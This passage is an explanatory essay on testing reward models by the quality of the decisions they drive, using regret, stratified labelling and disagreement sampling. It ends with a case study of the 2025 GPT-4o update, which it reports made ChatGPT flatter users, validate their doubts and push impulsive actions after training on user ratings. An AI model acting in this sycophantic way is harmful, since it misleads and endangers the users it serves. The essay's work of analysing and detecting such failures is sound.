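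More recent experiments are consistent with this. In Viswanathan and colleagues' 2026 GRPO runs with the weaker KL penalty, the reward model that was worst at telling right answers from wrong ones also led to by far the worst result on MATH, as one would expect. But the two reward models that were best at telling them apart ranked in the opposite order on MATH, and training with either one improved on the untrained model by less than three percentage points.

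## How to test a reward model on its decisions

Researchers in operations research, the mathematical study of decisions such as delivery routes and stock levels, face much the same problem as developers who use reward models. They often predict unknown costs and then choose the option with the lowest predicted cost, so they need predictions that lead to good choices. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, gives the example of a driver with two routes. One always costs 1, and the cost of the other depends on conditions such as the weather. Suppose the second route will cost 9 and the driver's model predicts 5. The error is 4, but the driver still takes the right route. If the second route will cost 0.9 and the model predicts 1.1, the error is only 0.2, but the driver takes the wrong route, which costs 0.1 more.

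The decision loss, which Elmachtoub and Grigas introduced in 2017, measures what the driver loses:

loss = c · w(ĉ) − c · w(c).

Here c lists the true costs, ĉ the predicted costs, and w( ) is the decision that would have the lowest cost if the costs in brackets were right. The first term is the true cost of the decision based on the predictions, and the second is the true cost of the best decision.

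For best-of-n, let each response's cost be minus its quality, and let w be a list with a 1 for the chosen response and a 0 for every other. The first term is then −q(chosen) and the second is −q(best), so the loss is the regret, q(best) − q(chosen).

A model that fits the data better can have a higher decision loss. In Liu's data, the cost of the second route depends on one measure of conditions, x, and the lower-cost option switches from one route to the other at about x = 1. The line with the best overall fit predicts the switch at x = 4, so a driver who relies on it takes the wrong route whenever x is between 1 and 4. Another line fits the data much worse but predicts the switch correctly.

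Wilder, Dilkina and Tambe (2018), in *Melding the Data-Decisions Pipeline*, found the same thing in experiments. They trained small neural networks either to minimise prediction error or to maximise the quality of the resulting decision. In one task, an advertiser picks ten of 100 channels to reach as many of 500 customers as possible, and the model predicts how likely each channel is to reach each customer.

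| Model | Mean squared error | Customers reached |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, trained on decisions | 0.0087 | 72.6 |
| Two layers, trained on decisions | 0.0171 | 67.6 |
| One layer, trained on accuracy | 0.0005 | 45.6 |
| Two layers, trained on accuracy | 0.0005 | 18.9 |
| Random forest, trained on accuracy | 0.0004 | 72.4 |
| Random choice | – | 18.9 |

The one-layer network trained on decisions had 17 times the error of the one trained on accuracy, but its choices reached 59% more customers. It greatly overestimated each channel's total reach. Most channels had a true total below 1, and it predicted at least 13 for all of them. But the predicted totals rose and fell with the true ones (r² = 0.94), so it could still identify the best channels.

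The random forest, a method that averages many decision trees, was the most accurate model and tied for the best decisions. The data in this task allowed nearly perfect predictions, and a perfect prediction always leads to the best decision. In two tasks with real data, where accurate prediction was impossible, the better of the two networks trained on decisions beat the forest. In one, the goal was to pick ten films that together featured as many well-known actors as possible. The network's picks featured 29.8 actors and the forest's featured 15.7, about the same as random choice.

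Liu's explanation fits these results. Training on decisions can help when no model of the chosen type can match the true pattern, as when someone fits a straight line to a curve. The model has to be wrong somewhere, and training on decisions puts the errors where they do little harm. If the model can match the pattern, ordinary training on prediction error can learn faster, because the decision loss ignores much of the information in the data. Lee, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*, likewise stress that accuracy and good decisions don't inherently conflict. They prove that, for a class of smooth problems, training on regret amounts to removing the part of the prediction error that can't affect the decision, rescaling the rest, and correcting what remains. When software picks one response, an error that adds the same constant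 to every score can't affect which one it picks.

Training on the decision loss is difficult because a small change in a prediction usually leaves the decision, and so the loss, unchanged. Researchers therefore train on smoother substitutes. Testing is much easier because it only requires calculating the loss.

### Building the test

The developer starts by specifying a decision to test, such as which of four drafts to show the user, and how harmful a mistake would be. "Judge the quality of answers" is too vague to test. For a choice among drafts, the developer needs a quality scale on which equal differences matter equally to users. For a pass-or-fail decision, the developer needs to know how much harm a false accept and a false reject would each cause, which also determines the cut-off.

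The test should generate candidates the same way the deployed system does, using prompts from real users and the same language model, instructions, sampling settings and number of drafts. If the system removes near-duplicate drafts before scoring, the test should too. Candidates that are easier to tell apart make the scorer look better than it is, as happened when Landesberg added deliberately bad answers.

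The tester then runs the software's real selection rule on the scores, including its rounding and its handling of ties and unreadable judge verdicts. If the software breaks ties at random, the tester can use the average quality of the tied responses, which removes the luck of a single draw. If it keeps the first of the tied responses, the tester must present them in the deployed system's order.

People who label the responses shouldn't see the scores or know which response the software chose. To calculate regret or recovery, they have to label every candidate, since any of them might be the best. Comparing two scorers takes fewer labels. For scorers A and B,

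regret(A) − regret(B) = [q(best) − q(A's choice)] − [q(best) − q(B's choice)] = q(B's choice) − q(A's choice).

The quality of the best response cancels out, so labellers only need to rate the two responses the scorers chose. When both scorers choose the same response, the difference is zero and labellers don't need to rate it.

The main result is the average regret, but a breakdown by score margin shows where it comes from. Suppose a developer tests best-of-4 on 400 prompts and gets these results:

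| Margin between the top two scores | Prompts | Wrong choices | Average regret of a wrong choice | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tied) | 80 | 40 | 0.05 | 2.0 |
| Above 0, up to 0.1 | 120 | 36 | 0.05 | 1.8 |
| Above 0.1 | 200 | 10 | 0.60 | 6.0 |

The average regret is 9.8/400, or about 0.025. Close calls account for 76 of the 86 wrong choices but only 39% of the regret. A developer who saw only the number of wrong choices might work on a better tie-breaker, even though the ten confident mistakes cause more of the regret.

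Each result also needs a confidence interval, and the usual formula for independent observations can make it far too narrow. With 100 prompts and 16 responses to each, there are 12,000 pairs. If the scorer orders 75% of them correctly and the pairs are independent, the standard error is 0.4 percentage points. But pairs from the same prompt share responses and a subject. In the extreme case where the scorer gets all of a prompt's pairs right or all of them wrong, there are effectively only 100 independent observations, and the standard error is 4.3 percentage points.

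Resampling whole prompts avoids this. The tester draws 100 prompts at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, keeps all the responses to each and recalculates the result. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results give the interval. When comparing two scorers, the tester should use the same prompts for both in each repetition.

The tester needs labels as well as scores to calculate the interval. Landesberg and Narayan used a judge's raw scores to estimate the average quality of whole systems. The 95% intervals missed the true value in all 50 runs because they allowed for sampling error but not for the judge's bias. Intervals that used some labels to correct the bias and allowed for the uncertainty of the correction contained the true value about 95% of the time.

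The developer should choose the cut-off, the tie margin and all other settings before the final test. Otherwise, the developer may pick settings that only happen to suit the test prompts. If a developer tries 20 equally good settings and the measured regret of each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the lowest of the 20 will look about 0.019 better than it is, on average. The simplest safeguard is to choose the settings on one set of prompts and report the results on another.

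### Testing again after a change

A test result applies to one combination of language model, instructions and scorer. Changing any of them can change the candidates or their scores. Landesberg and Narayan propose a cheap check for a new system. The developer first uses labels from the old system to fit a curve from the judge's scores to quality, then labels a small sample of the new system's responses and calculates

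average error = average of (label − quality predicted from the score).

If the average error is close to zero, the developer can keep using the curve. Otherwise, they should fit a new one or stop reporting quality levels for that system. In the experiment, the curve passed the check for three new systems and failed for the deliberately unhelpful one.

The large error on the unhelpful system was easy to detect, but a small shift is much harder. With 50 labels and errors that have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error is 0.028, so a shift of 0.03 would usually go unnoticed. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 350 labels.

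The check suits decisions that depend on the level of quality, such as whether a system is good enough to release. It isn't enough for best-of-n, because if a new language model writes four very similar drafts, the average error could be zero while the scorer picks among them at random. The developer therefore has to measure regret again, though a smaller sample may be enough to detect a large deterioration.

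### Which cases to label

A scorer may make most of its mistakes near the cut-off, where there are few outputs, so a random sample gives little information about those mistakes. Suppose a scorer passes or fails 10,000 outputs. It gets 20% of the 500 outputs near the cut-off wrong, and 0.5% of the other 9,500. On average, that makes 100 errors near the cut-off and 47.5 elsewhere, for an overall accuracy of 98.5%.

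If the tester can label 400 cases, they could choose them at random or label 200 in each group. The standard error of an error rate p measured on n cases is √(p(1 − p)/n).

| | 400 random labels | 200 labels per group |
|---|---|---|
| Labels near the cut-off | about 20 | 200 |
| Standard error, near the cut-off | 0.089 | 0.028 |
| Standard error, far from it | 0.0036 | 0.0050 |
| Standard error, overall | 0.0060 | 0.0049 |

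The random sample gives a 95% interval for the error rate near the cut-off of about 2% to 38%, which is almost useless. With 200 labels in the group, the interval is about 14% to 26%. (It is narrower still if the tester only cares about these particular 500 cases, because the sample covers 40% of them.)

Labelling equal numbers means that the tester has to reweight the results. A typical outcome would be 40 errors near the cut-off and one far from it. Dividing 41 by 400 gives an error rate of 10.25%, about seven times the true rate, because half the labels come from a group that makes up only 5% of the cases. The correct estimate weights each group by its real share:

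0.05 × 40/200 + 0.95 × 1/200 = 0.01 + 0.00475 = 1.475%.

The standard error of this estimate comes from the same weights. If group j makes up a share w_j of all cases, has an error rate of p_j and gets n_j labels, the variance is approximately

sum over groups of w_j² × p_j(1 − p_j) / n_j.

Dividing the labels in proportion to w_j × √(p_j(1 − p_j)) gives the most precise estimate of the overall error rate. That means about 92 labels near the cut-off and 308 elsewhere, with a standard error of 0.0044. A tester who mainly wants to know the error rate near the cut-off should label more cases there.

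Labelling the same number of answers from each group can also make the overall estimate worse. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, simulated 5,000 audits of GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions, with the answers grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 labels, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points when each group got the same number of labels, and 2.46 when each got a number in proportion to its size. The groups differed greatly in size, so equal numbers put too many labels in small groups and too few in the largest. The standard formula gives a typical error of about 2.8 points for an ordinary random sample, so grouping by confidence helped only modestly even with proportional numbers.

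### Why close cases aren't enough

Close cases are the most likely to reveal a mistake, but Choi and colleagues warn that checking mostly low-confidence answers under-represents errors the model makes confidently. Those errors can also do the most harm. In the example with 10,000 outputs, suppose that an error near the cut-off does 1 unit of harm, because the output was borderline anyway, and an error far from it does 20. The total harm is then 100 units near the cut-off and 950 elsewhere, so a tester who labelled only the close cases would miss about 90% of it.

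Confident errors are hard to find even when a tester looks for them. If the error rate is 0.5%, a sample of 200 has a 37% chance of containing no errors. Finding none in 200 only shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1.5%, which still allows for about 140 errors among the 9,500 cases. If some errors would be especially harmful, such as approving code that deletes files, it makes sense to group the outputs that could lead to them separately and label more of those outputs, whatever their scores.

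Liu recommends labelling cases near the point where the decision changes, but to train a model rather than to measure its errors. The method calculates a region that very probably contains the true costs. If every point in the region leads to the same decision, more labels for that case can't change the decision. In the driver's example, more data is unnecessary for conditions where the second route costs between 4 and 6, since the other route costs 1. For AI systems, Liu suggests collecting preference labels on prompts where plausible models lead to different decisions, not just different scores.

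This saves labels if the region is reliable. But a reward model that confidently prefers a wrong answer would appear to need no more labels in the cases where it needs them most. A tester therefore can't rely only on the model's own confidence to find its mistakes.

### Labelling where two scorers disagree

Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, choose test cases by comparing reward models with each other. They put every model's scores on a scale from 0 to 1. For each pair of reward models, A and B, they then look for the pairs of responses that maximise

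|[A(first) − A(second)] − [B(first) − B(second)]|,

which is the difference between the two models' score margins. A judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decides which response is better.

Ten reward models form 45 pairs, so ten cases per pair require 450 judgements, compared with the 10,000 needed to label every pair of responses in the pool. Luo and colleagues repeated the procedure five times with different prompts and language models, and the ranking of the reward models hardly changed. The ranking varied much more when they picked the ten cases for each pair of models at random. The judge agreed with the majority of three human researchers on 94.5% of a sample of 200 cases.

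The method is therefore an efficient way to find out which of two reward models is right when they strongly disagree. But its results are weak evidence of how often either is right in general. The judge agreed with the best reward model in 91.6% of its selected cases and with the worst in 24.9%. These figures aren't comparable with ordinary accuracy. When two models prefer different responses, exactly one agrees with the judge, so their rates must average 50% however good both are. The average over all ten models was 49.9%.

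Suppose two scorers, A and B, judge 10,000 pairs of responses. Both are right on 9,850 and both are wrong on 50. On the other 100, A alone is right on 80 and B alone on 20. Their overall accuracies are 99.3% and 98.7%, but on the pairs where they disagree, A scores 80% and B scores 20%. Testing only on disagreements leaves out the 50 mistakes they share. Shared mistakes may well be common, because many reward models learn from similar data and may share a preference for long or confident answers.

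A tester can avoid most of this bias by labelling a random sample of the disagreements instead of the most extreme ones. Counting the disagreements requires no labels. In the example they make up 1% of the pairs, and A's lead on them is 60 percentage points, so its lead over all pairs is 0.01 × 60, or 0.6 points. The same calculation works for regret:

difference in average regret = share of prompts with different choices × average difference in quality on those prompts.

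To measure each scorer's regret, and not only the difference in regret between them, the tester also needs a random sample of the prompts on which they agree.

Selecting by margin can also rank a pair of responses on which the scorers agree above one on which they disagree. If A gives the first response a lead of 0.9 and B gives it a lead of 0.1, the formula gives 0.8, although both scorers would choose the same response. If A prefers the first by 0.3 and B prefers the second by 0.3, the formula gives 0.6, and the scorers would choose different responses. For best-of-n, it is better to look directly for pairs where the choices differ.

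Luo and colleagues also trained a reward model on 4,500 selected cases. Its overall score on RewardBench 2 rose from 56.8% to 59.9%, but its score on the Focus subset fell from 64.2% to 58.8% and its safety score from 78.0% to 76.4%. They attribute the declines to the limited size and range of the training set. Whatever the cause, a collection of extreme disagreements can't replace a representative sample.

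### Objections to the test

A decision-focused test covers only one decision, and a developer may want to use the same reward model for several. A model that does well on one decision can do badly on another. Wilder and colleagues' advertising network was very good at picking the ten best channels, but a developer who used it to buy every channel with a predicted reach of at least five customers would have bought all 100.

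Labels account for most of the expense, but the developer can reuse them. If people have rated four responses to each of 400 prompts, the developer can use those ratings to simulate best-of-2, best-of-4 and any cut-off. Training is an exception because it produces new responses that nobody has rated. Testing a reward model for training requires at least a short training run, with new ratings at several points, since the reward model that looks best early on may not be best later.

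People may also disagree about how bad each kind of mistake is, but a tester can often show that the disagreement doesn't affect which scorer to choose. Suppose one scorer makes 10 false accepts and 60 false rejects on a test set, and another makes 20 of each. If a false accept is k times as bad as a false reject, the weighted totals are 10k + 60 and 20k + 20, so the first scorer is better whenever k is above 4. A safety team that sets k at 20 and a product team that sets it at 6 should choose the same scorer. They would need to settle on a value only if just one of them set k below 4. Using pairwise accuracy instead doesn't avoid the problem, because it gives every mistake the same weight.

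Labels are scarce, especially when options are so close that each comparison needs hundreds of votes. Labelling only the prompts where two scorers choose differently can greatly reduce the number needed. Replacing people with a second judge often reduces it less than expected, because people still have to label enough of the judge's verdicts to measure its error rates. Choi and colleagues calculated how many human labels this would take for 56 combinations of a judge and a model on their text questions. Only six combinations would need fewer labels than having people check the answers directly, and none would on questions with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly but would have needed four times as many labels as direct checking. GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been nearly as accurate.

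The most serious objection is that tuning a scorer to one decision may make it worse at others. There is some evidence, though, that the benefit can extend beyond the training cases. In *DT²*, Amad and van der Schaar (2026) studied digital twins, computer models of real systems that people use to compare plans, such as treatments for a patient. They kept the usual training loss and added a term that rewards ranking plans correctly and gives little weight to plans of nearly equal value. On a set of simulated control tasks, regret fell by more than half while squared error rose by 17%, and the twins also ranked plans that were not in the training data more accurately.

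That is encouraging, but it concerns new plans for the same kind of goal, and none of the models were reward models. A developer who tunes a reward model to one decision should also test it on another and keep measuring pairwise accuracy within prompts. A sharp fall in that accuracy would suggest that the model has lost information that a later use may need.

### The GPT-4o update

A decision-focused test can still mislead if its labels leave out something important. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28. The update had made the model too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

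OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Such ratings can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, so testing them separately would not have predicted the result.

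OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good before the release, as did the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model. But none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases specifically tracked flattery. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't made that research part of the release process. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable numbers, and it released the update.

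An A/B test is close to a decision-focused test because it compares the two versions on real users. But OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, and the update had trained the model partly on the same kind of ratings. Good ratings in the test were therefore weak evidence that the training had gone well. If users liked being flattered, flattery would raise both the reward and the test results.

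Suppose people prefer a new version in 55% of conversations and the old one in 45%, but the new version encourages a harmful decision in 2%. If a preferred answer counts as 1 and a harmful decision as −20, the new version gains 0.10 per conversation from preferences and loses 0.40 from harm. In an A/B test that records only preferences, the new version would look better. To detect the harm, the developer has to include conversations in which agreeing with the user could be dangerous, and have people label the consequences of each answer as well as how much they like it.

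Wrongly accepting the update could also do much more harm than wrongly rejecting it. A wrong rejection would have left users with the previous version for longer, while a wrong acceptance exposed a very large number of people to the update's faults. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Even a moderate chance that the testers were right could therefore have justified a delay.

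OpenAI later called the release the wrong decision. It said it would add evaluations of flattery to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the A/B tests looked good.
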